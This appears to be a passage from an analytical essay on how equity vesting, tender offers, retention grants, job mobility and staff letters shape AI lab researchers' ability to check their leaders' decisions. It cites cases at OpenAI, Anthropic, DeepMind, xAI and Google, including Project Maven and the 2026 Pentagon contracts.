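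OpenAI soon told former employees in a letter that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would remove such clauses from its standard exit papers. If OpenAI did what the letter said, Kokotajlo kept the vested units he had expected to lose.

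The provision could have done harm even if OpenAI never cancelled a unit, because employees who signed gave the company no reason to cancel anything. The threat of cancellation, like a threat to quit, could have most of its effect without anyone carrying it out.

The change made it safer to speak after leaving. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a court for permission to argue that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission (Fortune, 2025). But confidentiality still limited what people could disclose. When Kokotajlo and others went public with their concerns in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that their charges seemed thin partly because of agreements they had signed to work there.

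### Who may sell, and when

A company can also make leaving costly by restricting when and how much former employees may sell, without cancelling any of their shares. In at least two of OpenAI's tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million worth of shares and current employees up to $10 million, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2024). Former employees also typically had to wait to sell until months after current employees did.

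Someone with $10 million in vested units could therefore sell all of them if she stayed until the next offer, but only a fifth if she left first. She would still own the other $8 million, but she would have to wait for another offer without knowing when it would come, what price it would set or whether the company would let her take part. Newsio (2024) reported in another CNBC story that current and former employees had grown more worried about this after learning that OpenAI could take back vested equity.

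In June 2024 OpenAI said that it would treat current and former employees the same. That December it let both groups sell shares to the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which planned to buy up to $1.6 billion worth at $210 each. Fortune (2024) reported that only people who had received their stock more than two years earlier could sell. The rule applied equally to both groups, so it did not punish anyone for leaving. But recent recruits who wanted to resign had no cash from the sale to live on.

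The sales soon grew much larger. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff reportedly sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Insiders Cash-Out $14B Before IPO* (2026) put the total that employees and early backers had taken out by June 2026 at $14 billion, though OpenAI had not confirmed the figure. By then the company had also begun preparing confidentially to list its shares. Large sales weaken retention pay's hold on staff, because those who have already cashed out can better afford to resign.

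### Retention grants, and a researcher who left anyway

Labs have also responded to competition with retention grants. In August 2025, while Meta was offering some researchers very large sums to move, OpenAI reportedly promised special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, paid over two years. The awards were reportedly worth several million dollars each for the most sought-after researchers. Recipients then had a new reason to stay until 2027, regardless of what OpenAI decided during that time.

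A chief executive with no shares to forfeit can threaten to quit with less money at stake than the employees who would have to follow him. Altman owns no equity in OpenAI and received a salary of $76,001 in 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned in public that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and that his first shares would have vested after six. He chose not to wait the remaining two months, although many of the employees in the studies of stock options did wait for theirs to vest.

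Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He was therefore objecting to the direction of the whole industry, and retention pay should be most effective at deterring resignations over that kind of objection. His resignation shows that it does not deter everyone. Mills does not report what Coxon's unvested shares were worth, so it is unclear how much money he was willing to give up.

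Leaving early made Coxon more convincing. Critics often suspect that AI researchers exaggerate the power of their models to raise the value of their companies, and Coxon could answer that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably kept their stock. But Coxon still held shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in frontier AI.

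Coxon and Kokotajlo may also be unusual. Researchers who share their worries but stay for the money do not appear in the news, and nobody knows how many there are. The two cases show that unvested equity does not stop everyone from leaving, but not how strongly it deters most people.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, in an offering worth $81 billion. About 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth $232 billion in total (Compton 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages almost $44 million each, though a few very large holdings probably pull the average far above what a typical employee has. Coxon's first shares would have vested at about the same time.

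The listing will gradually allow staff to sell their vested shares on the open market. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. Someone with $5 million in vested shares could raise $500,000 on the first day and a further $1.75 million after the results, if the price held. After that, most employees can sell only through a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Regulators require at least 30 days between making such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is imposing 60 days on many of its staff.

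These plans are meant to prevent insider trading and let executives speak more openly with their staff, which could help researchers learn what the leaders intend. But under them, a researcher who decides to resign in protest cannot quickly sell her shares first. If her resignation makes investors nervous and the share price falls, she bears part of the loss. She could not legally trade on secret information anyway, but the 60-day wait applies even if she has none.

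Anthropic's lock-up schedule seems fairer to former employees than OpenAI's early tender offers were. It puts current and former employees in the same group for the first 76 days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so people who leave need not wait longer to sell than those who stay. The largest single release in the published schedule, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the first-quarter 2027 results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that the seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year.

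If Anthropic's staff behave like the employees in the earlier studies, more of them should leave once they have sold enough equity to feel secure, perhaps from the middle of 2027. Some of those departures will be unrelated to how the company is run. But the staff as a whole will be better able to afford to quit in protest than they were before the listing, especially those whose equity has mostly vested. Recent recruits who quit will still forfeit most of their equity.

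A public share price also gives everyone a running estimate of what each decision costs. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on the second, a fall of about a fifth. Executives would see at once how investors reacted to a threatened walkout, which could make the threat more effective. But employees would also see within minutes how a cautious decision had affected their savings, and might turn against whoever had made it.

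### Terms that would loosen the tie

The simplest reform is to guarantee that nobody loses vested equity, or the chance to sell it, for leaving or criticising the company. OpenAI promised both protections in 2024. A contractual right would be safer than a promise in a letter, since new leaders could change the policy. The guarantee would do very little to weaken retention, because it does not affect the unvested equity that keeps people in their jobs.

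Front-loaded vesting, which gives employees more of their grant in the early years, would go further. If the researcher in the earlier example had a grant that vested 40% in the first year, then 30%, 20% and 10%, she would have $7.2 million left to lose after one year instead of $9 million, and $3.6 million after two years instead of $6 million. Pave, a company that sells pay data and software, says this reduces the number of "workplace prisoners", people who stay only for their equity, but warns that more people may leave after two or three years. Researchers who want their objections to count would favor front-loading because it makes leaving easier, though a lab's managers would see that as a drawback.

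Labs could also let some people keep their unvested equity when they leave. Many companies already do this for retiring executives, whose equity either vests at once or continues to vest on its original schedule, according to the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer. A lab could do the same for researchers who resign over safety and do not join a competitor. Researchers would then give up less money by leaving for a university, but no less by leaving for a rival, which would offset the bias toward rivals that retention pay creates.

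If a lab let researchers who leave on principle keep vesting, it would be hard to decide who qualifies. A researcher who simply wanted a rest could claim to be leaving on principle, while managers who judged her reasons would have an interest in rejecting them. A fixed rule, such as continued vesting for anyone who stays out of frontier AI for two years, would avoid that judgement but would pay many people who had no objection to the lab's conduct. A researcher whose equity kept vesting on the old schedule would also still lose money whenever her criticism hurt the company. Vesting the equity at once and letting her sell it would avoid this.

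Faster vesting has its own risks, at least when executives receive it. Ladika and Sautner (2019), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied the same accounting reform as Jochem and colleagues. They found that chief executives whose options vested early cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and sold more of their shares. In a lab, executives who could cash out sooner might care less about a disaster several years away. A lab could avoid this by loosening the terms for researchers while keeping long vesting periods for the executives who decide when to release a model.

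Donors, as well as rivals, could replace what a researcher forfeits. After Kokotajlo left OpenAI, one supporter suggested raising money to cover a substantial part of his loss. Fully compensating the researcher in the example for moving to the university would cost $9.9 million, and doing the same for 20 people like her would cost almost $200 million. Donors might pay that for a few researchers whose testimony was especially valuable, but they are unlikely to pay it for enough researchers to stop a lab's work.

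## Does high mobility strengthen the check or remove it?

Faster vesting, or a right to keep equity after resigning, would make researchers freer to move between labs. Whether this would give them more influence over a lab's leaders depends on how they use that freedom. Easy movement makes a threat to quit more believable, but it also lets unhappy researchers leave one at a time, so a lab can lose its critics without changing anything they objected to. Apart from November 2023, most of the well-known moves since 2020 have been scattered in this way, and they seem to have changed pay more than policy.

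### Why outside offers should help

A researcher who threatens to leave is more likely to gain by leaving if she has a good outside offer. She can also act quickly, resigning the same week as a decision she rejects. Leaders who know that most of their researchers have such offers should try to keep them content before anyone complains.

California law also makes it easier for researchers to leave. The state, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, does not enforce noncompete clauses, so the "strict noncompetes" that Fortune (2025) mentions as a way to keep AI researchers can work only elsewhere. Employers can still sue over trade secrets. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from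 job candidates.

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs respond to criticism partly because they are scared their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. He was urging employees to object more, so he had a reason to stress their power. Labs do put a lot of effort into hiring. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026), which tracks careers through public profiles, found that recruiting and human resources made up 9.2% of staff at six AI labs, a higher share than at the large technology companies. But a lab that is good at recruiting can also replace people who leave in protest.

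Leaders also need to satisfy staff only on the issues that would make them leave. Researchers told Axios that, besides money, they cared about computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A lab can offer all of these without becoming more careful. It can also try to persuade its staff that it is responsible, which may be easier than changing a policy.

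### Why the strongest critics leave first

Hirschman's warning about easy exit came from a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which gave poor service even though trucks competed for the same freight. The customers who minded most switched to trucks, and they were the ones who would have complained loudest if they had had no alternative. The government covered the railways' losses, so managers could also ignore the lost business. Hirschman similarly argued that if the parents who care most about education can move their children to private schools, public schools lose the parents most likely to fight for improvements.

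The same thing can happen in a lab. Among researchers with equal pay, equity and outside offers, those with the highest D, the value of no longer serving a decision they reject, gain the most by leaving. When outside offers improve slightly, the strongest critics therefore leave first.

Suppose a lab has 200 researchers, 80 of whom think it tests its models too little. If 60 of those 80 left at once, the main project would stop, so together they could force the leaders to test more. Instead they leave separately as job offers arrive. Each year half of the remaining objectors and a tenth of the other researchers leave, and the lab replaces them all with people who do not share the objection.

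| Year | Objectors at the start | Objectors who leave | Others who leave | Total departures | Share of staff who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 12 | 52 | 74% |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 16 | 36 | 82% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 28 | 86% |

By the end of the second year, 60 objectors have left, enough to have stopped the project if they had left together. The lab does no more testing than before, and the 20 objectors who remain are too few to stop the project by quitting. Meanwhile, the share of staff who stay has risen every year, so anyone judging the lab by its turnover would think its researchers were becoming happier with how it was run.

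The number of objectors falls more slowly if some recruits agree with them. If 40% of recruits did, the same share as in the original staff, the lab would have about 40 objectors after three years instead of 10. But people who dislike how a lab is run are less likely to apply to it, and high pay may attract recruits who care less about how it is run. A source told Axios that Amodei worried about people joining Anthropic for the money and not the mission.

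Some critics will stay despite generous offers because they think they do more good inside the lab. Hirschman's argument applies best to people who expect their objections to achieve nothing.

OpenAI's history partly fits the idea that easy exit weakens criticism from within. Amodei left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. Together they would have been only 2% of the 770 people at OpenAI in November 2023. But the directors who fired Altman that month badly needed senior employees to defend their decision, and several people who might have done so were by then running a competitor. Sutskever and Murati, who had supplied most of the case against Altman, both left in 2024 and started their own labs. None of these departures ended criticism inside OpenAI, as Kokotajlo's resignation showed, but they removed some of its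 most senior supporters.

### Protest or a better offer?

When turnover is high, leaders may not notice that some researchers are leaving in protest. Suppose one lab normally loses two researchers a month and another loses 15, and five more leave each lab over the same decision. At the first lab, departures rise from two to seven. If ordinary resignations are independent of one another, chance alone would produce seven or more departures in only about one month in 220, so managers will probably ask what went wrong. At the second lab, departures rise from 15 to 20, and chance alone would produce at least that many in about one month in eight.

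Resignation letters and exit interviews can help explain why people leave, but people often have several reasons at once. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former Google DeepMind employees attributed the lab's recent departures to a mix of lucrative offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. A manager could respond to these reasons by paying more, moving faster or doing nothing.

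xAI is an extreme case. All 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders had reportedly left by 28 March 2026 (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). One had started a venture capital firm and another had cited his health. In February, when about half had gone, Fortune (2026) called the number of exits unusual but could not establish exactly why the co-founders had left. Musk said that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". He did not specify whether they had left by choice, according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*.

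If any of the co-founders meant to restrain Musk, the public could not tell what they wanted him to do. He said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Fortune, 2026). He thus treated the loss of his founding team as part of his plan. His rocket company, SpaceX, had already bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, so the departures before then had not deterred him from the merger.

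### The work moves with the researcher

A researcher who leaves one frontier lab for another takes her skills with her. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% went to a direct competitor. These departures may have slowed DeepMind a little, but its competitors could go faster.

This is a real gain if the new employer is more careful and the researcher objected to the old lab's carelessness. It achieves much less if the researcher thinks nobody should build such systems yet. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the direction of the whole industry, two of the company's senior safety researchers supported much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks wrote that companies carry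 on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If he is right, losing researchers to a rival may make a lab even less willing to slow down, because the rival is now stronger.

### How often researchers move

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), which used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of recruits were still at each company at the end of their second year. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small. SignalFire's 2026 report did not update these rates.

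The most recent hiring and departure figures come from Zeki Data, a British company, and appear in Nolan's article. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. It counted how many people each lab hired for every one who left.

| Lab | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied departures per year | Hires for each departure (Nolan) |
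|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64%, for the whole company | 20% | 3 in 2025 |
| xAI | No figure, as too new | No figure | No figure |

Most researchers, then, do not change labs every few months. The departure rate implied for Anthropic is close to the roughly 9% that SignalFire's 2026 report gives for engineers at large technology companies. But a lab of 1,000 people that loses 18% a year still loses 15 a month, as many as the busy lab in the earlier example. OpenAI's leaders could therefore easily overlook a handful of protest resignations.

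Anthropic's ratio of 22 hires to each departure mostly reflects its growth rather than how content its staff are. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by 152% a year on average since 2022. If it grew at that rate in 2025, it lost about seven people for every 100 it had at the start of the year and hired about 159. If it had lost the same seven but grown at DeepMind's rate of 27% a year, the ratio would have been about 5. By the same calculation, OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, lost about 21 for every 100. Anthropic still does best, but its lead is smaller than it appears from the ratios of hires to departures.

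The sources also disagree. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all adding engineers only two to three times as fast as they lost them. This is close to Zeki's figure for Meta, and Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gave Meta's ratio as two to one. But it is very far from Zeki's figure for Anthropic. SignalFire counted engineers of all kinds over a slightly different period, which may explain part of the difference.

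SignalFire's 2025 report also found that for every engineer who went from Anthropic to OpenAI, eight went the other way. Between Anthropic and DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire accepted that some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff to lose. The OpenAI ratio may also be based on a small number of moves. The Pragmatic Engineer, a technology newsletter, listed Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks among the companies Anthropic hired from most, but not OpenAI.

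DeepMind offers the best test of whether a steady loss of staff forces leaders to change. Its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, though Zeki compiled the data before that quarter ended. Many older employees had joined to do open-ended research and resented having to build products for Google. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some papers. In July 2026 it reported that DeepMind had also moved most of the scientists behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, to other projects, many connected with Google's Gemini models.

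These departures do not seem to have won researchers back their old freedom. Google kept its focus on Gemini, and its staff wanted incompatible things. Some disliked the commercial race, while others were frustrated that Google was not winning it. Hassabis handed over day-to-day control of the lab in August 2026, on the afternoon that four prominent researchers left to found a start-up, but nothing Nolan reports suggests that dissatisfied researchers forced him to. In the 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Hassabis had recommended voting with one's feet. Many of his researchers later left, and the lab still moved away from the kind of work they had joined to do.

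### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out to staff a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. He often made offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), a list that software compiled from public reports, counts 13 researchers who moved to Meta from other frontier labs in June 2025, including all three people in OpenAI's Zurich office. It attributes 24 of the 41 moves it found between January 2025 and August 2026 to Meta. These counts are rough, since another Keenable page lists only 14 moves for almost the same period.

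OpenAI responded by promising its large retention awards that August. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Zuckerberg had not approached, and he said his employees were staying anyway. SignalFire's retention figures for Anthropic support him, but they predate Meta's campaign.

Meta's recruiting campaign showed that outside offers give researchers power over their pay. None of the reported counteroffers included a change in how a lab trained or released its models. This is unsurprising, since an employer trying to keep someone who has been offered more money will naturally offer more money too. A researcher who objected to her lab's decision could have used an offer from Meta to demand that the lab change it, but she would have had to say so and turn down a pay rise if the lab offered nothing else.

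Offers to individuals also make it harder for researchers to act as a group. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI in November 2023, but Zuckerberg picked out the people he wanted for Meta. If he took the five researchers who were hardest for a lab to replace, their remaining colleagues would have less power to pressure its leadership by threatening to quit. Axios reported that several of his recruits soon left Meta, some for OpenAI.

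### Leaving to start a lab

Well-known researchers can also leave to found a company. Anthropic is the largest company started this way so far. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with two colleagues, promising to release no product before a safe superintelligence. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab. Researchers have left DeepMind to start companies too, among them David Silver, who led its work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first round.

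A senior researcher's threat to leave should be especially serious if she can found a lab, because she can take a group with her and set the new lab's rules. But the new lab needs money and computers, and it faces the same recruiters as other labs. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over the job. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders in a year. One was Lilian Weng, who said that being a co-founder was harming her health. Within days, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) counts three others who went from Thinking Machines to OpenAI, including the chief technology officer, who had also worked at OpenAI before.

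If people who leave often come back, leaders lose less from each departure, so L is smaller and there is less pressure to change a decision. But getting someone back can be expensive. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, left Google in 2021 because it refused to release a chatbot he had built. He founded Character.AI, and Google later paid about $2.7 billion to get him back and made him a co-leader of Gemini, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). He left again for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after returning.

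Mobility gives power to the researchers with the best offers, and they may want less caution. When Shazeer resigned from Google in 2021, he objected that it was too cautious. By the time he returned, Google was releasing its own chatbots. The success of OpenAI's ChatGPT explains that change far better than his resignation does, but Google still paid a great deal to bring back someone who had wanted it to move faster.

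### What Anthropic's founding did

Anthropic's founders had a stated disagreement with OpenAI, so their departure is a better test than most. Amodei has said his group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scale alone would not give them the right values. Contrary Research cites reports that the split followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and that some who left feared industry would capture the technology.

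If the departure was meant to discipline OpenAI, it failed on the reported point of disagreement. OpenAI became more commercial, taking another $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023. Anthropic may have had more influence later, as a competitor. In September 2023 it published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI published a comparable framework that December. The order suggests imitation, but governments and outside researchers were asking for such policies at the time, so OpenAI might well have written one anyway. Anthropic also gave OpenAI's directors a possible merger partner in November 2023, but the talks failed.

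There is better evidence that Anthropic gave dissenters a place to work. Engineers moved there from OpenAI and DeepMind far more often than they went the other way, and SignalFire attributed this partly to the autonomy and open debate that employees described. Some of those who moved will have wanted the shares. But Hubinger and Marks could publicly agree with much of a resigning colleague's warning while still working there, which is unusual in any company. However, Anthropic also privately circulated a draft federal law that would have made it hard for governments to halt dangerous AI development, and Wiblin complained that this secrecy left its own staff little chance to object. After public criticism, the company said it would rewrite part of the draft.

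A lab that attracts dissenters can make Hirschman's problem worse at other labs. The more attractive Anthropic is to researchers who worry about safety, the fewer of them will remain at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta to argue. The public gains only if Anthropic's extra care matters more than the criticism its rivals lose, and no available data measure either.

Anthropic's founding also added a strong competitor. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can take over the work of improving themselves. By his count, it had $131 billion in hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A company in that position must intensify the race to some degree, even if its leaders would prefer a slower one. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been one fewer leading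 lab, but there might also have been fewer safety researchers working on the most capable models. There is strong evidence that competition increased and that dissenters found somewhere they preferred to work, but only weak evidence that OpenAI changed course because they left.

### When mobility helps

Hirschman later found a case in which exit and voice strengthened each other. For decades East Germany's critics had tended to leave for the West, which weakened opposition at home. In 1989 so many people left at once and so publicly that others who had stayed began to march, and the government fell. Departures from a lab could similarly lead the remaining colleagues to speak up, but only if they see many people leave for the same reason.

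Researchers therefore gain most from mobility when they can leave together. The 60 objectors in the earlier example could have stopped a project in the first year but not in the second, although their outside offers were equally good throughout. They would have done better to agree on what they wanted from the leaders before anyone accepted a job, and to keep their offers in reserve. Such an agreement is much easier to keep when an employer is willing to hire the whole group, as Microsoft was, than when it wants only the top researchers.

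To check a lab's leadership, researchers must also say what would make them stay. All 11 of Musk's co-founders at xAI left, but they did so over years and without a common demand, so he had nothing to concede even if he had wanted to. At OpenAI in 2023, staff told the directors in a letter exactly what would keep them.

The lab must also be unable to quickly replace the people who leave. Zeki described DeepMind as having a net loss in large language models, because specialists in them and related systems made up 19.2% of those who left in the past year and only 15.6% of those who joined. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Its managers could reasonably think they were coping, unless the 19 knew things about Gemini that the 31 would need a year to learn. A threat to leave is strongest just before a major training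 run or release, when the lab cannot wait a year for new hires to learn.

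## When have departures or staff letters changed what a lab did?

Staff letters and resignations have changed what AI companies do, though rarely when the company had much to lose by changing. Google gave up a military contract in 2018 after thousands of employees objected, but it signed a broader one in 2026 despite similar protests. Labs have conceded more readily on what former employees may say in public. OpenAI reversed its exit agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind partly followed in 2026.

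In each of these seven episodes staff objected to a policy, whereas the letter of November 2023 was about who should run the company.

| Episode | Demand | People | Threat to leave | What the company did | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Drop a US military contract | 3,000 signed | Some threatened to resign and several did | Let the contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons | Bad publicity |
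| OpenAI's safety staff, 2024 | More priority and computing power for safety | Both leaders of one team, and others | They left, without a public ultimatum | Broke up the team, then set up a safety committee | It was starting to train a new model |
| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | End military contracts | About 200 | None reported | Gave no meaningful answer, according to staff | None needed |
| Google and OpenAI letter, early 2026 | Refuse to allow mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 | None reported, but one senior OpenAI employee left | OpenAI signed a contract, then promised to renegotiate parts of it | Customers boycotted ChatGPT |
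| Google's classified contract, April 2026 | Stay out of classified military work | About 600, later perhaps 1,000 | At least three resigned, one at a time | Kept the contract | Competitors had signed, and Anthropic had suffered for refusing |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US help in building the means to slow AI down | 1,134 at launch | None reported | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Both already favoured the idea |
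| DeepMind's ban on criticism, autumn 2026 | Remove a lifelong ban from contracts | Dozens of staff and two who had left | Both had already resigned | Promised not to enforce it after people leave | Press attention, and doubts that it was enforceable |

### Why Google gave up Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and so help choose targets. Google's part in it became public in March 2018, and 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in April, by Belfield's count. Managers defended the contract at first, while several employees resigned and others threatened to (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

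This is the clearest success for staff pressure because the managers changed their minds. It is less clear how much staff pressure influenced Google's decision that October to stop bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. The company said the work might conflict with its new principles, but also that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required.

Belfield explains the outcome using the political science concept of a veto player, anyone whose agreement is needed for a change. Google's managers and the government seem to have thought they needed only each other's agreement, but the staff could also block the deal. Veto players are good at keeping things as they are, which suited the staff in 2018, when the leading American AI companies did little military work.

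In a smaller case from the same spring, fifty AI researchers said they would stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centres had partnered with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The researchers could easily carry out their threat because they would lose neither their jobs nor any equity. But KAIST may have given up little, if it had never planned to build such weapons.

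Project Maven continued after Google withdrew and has reportedly helped to select targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In February 2025, Google removed its promise on weapons from its website. Two employees had already warned in 2018, while organising against a censored search engine that Google was building for China, that staff protests "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

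Belfield expected researchers' influence on military AI to shrink. He argued that experts have the most influence while an issue is new and the terms of the debate are unsettled, and that the people who wanted to work with the armed forces might in time become the more united side. He was less sure that researchers' bargaining power would shrink, because demand for them could grow as fast as the supply.

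### One letter to two companies

In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. In response, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court.

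Google and OpenAI were also negotiating with the Pentagon, and employees of both companies published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that they urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees made the same demand in a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already spoken up for Anthropic.

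The open letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at nearly a thousand. Most of the signatories worked at Google. When there were about 450, almost 400 were Google employees and the remaining 50 to 100 worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026, so no more than about 2% of them had signed by then, compared with 97% for the November 2023 letter.

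OpenAI signed a contract for "all lawful use", although it had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, quit over the controversy, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI had published only part of the contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

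The staff probably deserve only a small part of the credit for OpenAI's retreat. If the number of signatures had decided the matter, Google should have backed down first, but it later accepted terms that Bullock considered more permissive than OpenAI's. The companies differed more in how the public reacted. OpenAI's deal set off a boycott of its main product, while Google's attracted much less attention. Belfield had argued that companies that sell to consumers are more open to public pressure, and that technology workers were good at mobilising it. The letter may therefore have helped more by giving OpenAI's customers a reason to object than by making Altman fear losing staff.

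### Why the same protest failed at Google

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number later reached around a thousand, still only a third of the number who signed the letter against Project Maven. Google replied in a memo to staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

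Under the contract, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Bullock reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful.

The protest was less likely to succeed than the one in 2018 because C, what the leaders stood to lose by changing course, had risen. Google could turn down Maven and lose one contract. By 2026, the Pentagon had told every defence contractor to drop Anthropic, so Google risked losing more than one contract if it refused. Belfield's veto also depends on the government having no other supplier. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would not have kept such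 models out of military hands.

Organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google never clearly announced the Pentagon deal to its staff, so some employees did not know there was a letter to sign. Employees also knew they could be fired for protesting. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports that in 2024 Google fired 28 people who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI.

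Laura Nolan thought that layoffs across the industry had also weakened employees. This explanation fits Google as a whole better than DeepMind, which has not laid anyone off in years, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. But DeepMind's staff had no more success. In May 2024 about 200 of them, or 5% of the lab, asked its leaders to end military contracts and create a body to prevent new ones. Months later, employees said they had received no meaningful response, according to a Time magazine report relayed by البوابة التقنية in *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024). Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, also suggests that AI workers have resisted less in recent years, though some of the evidence is not from peer-reviewed research.

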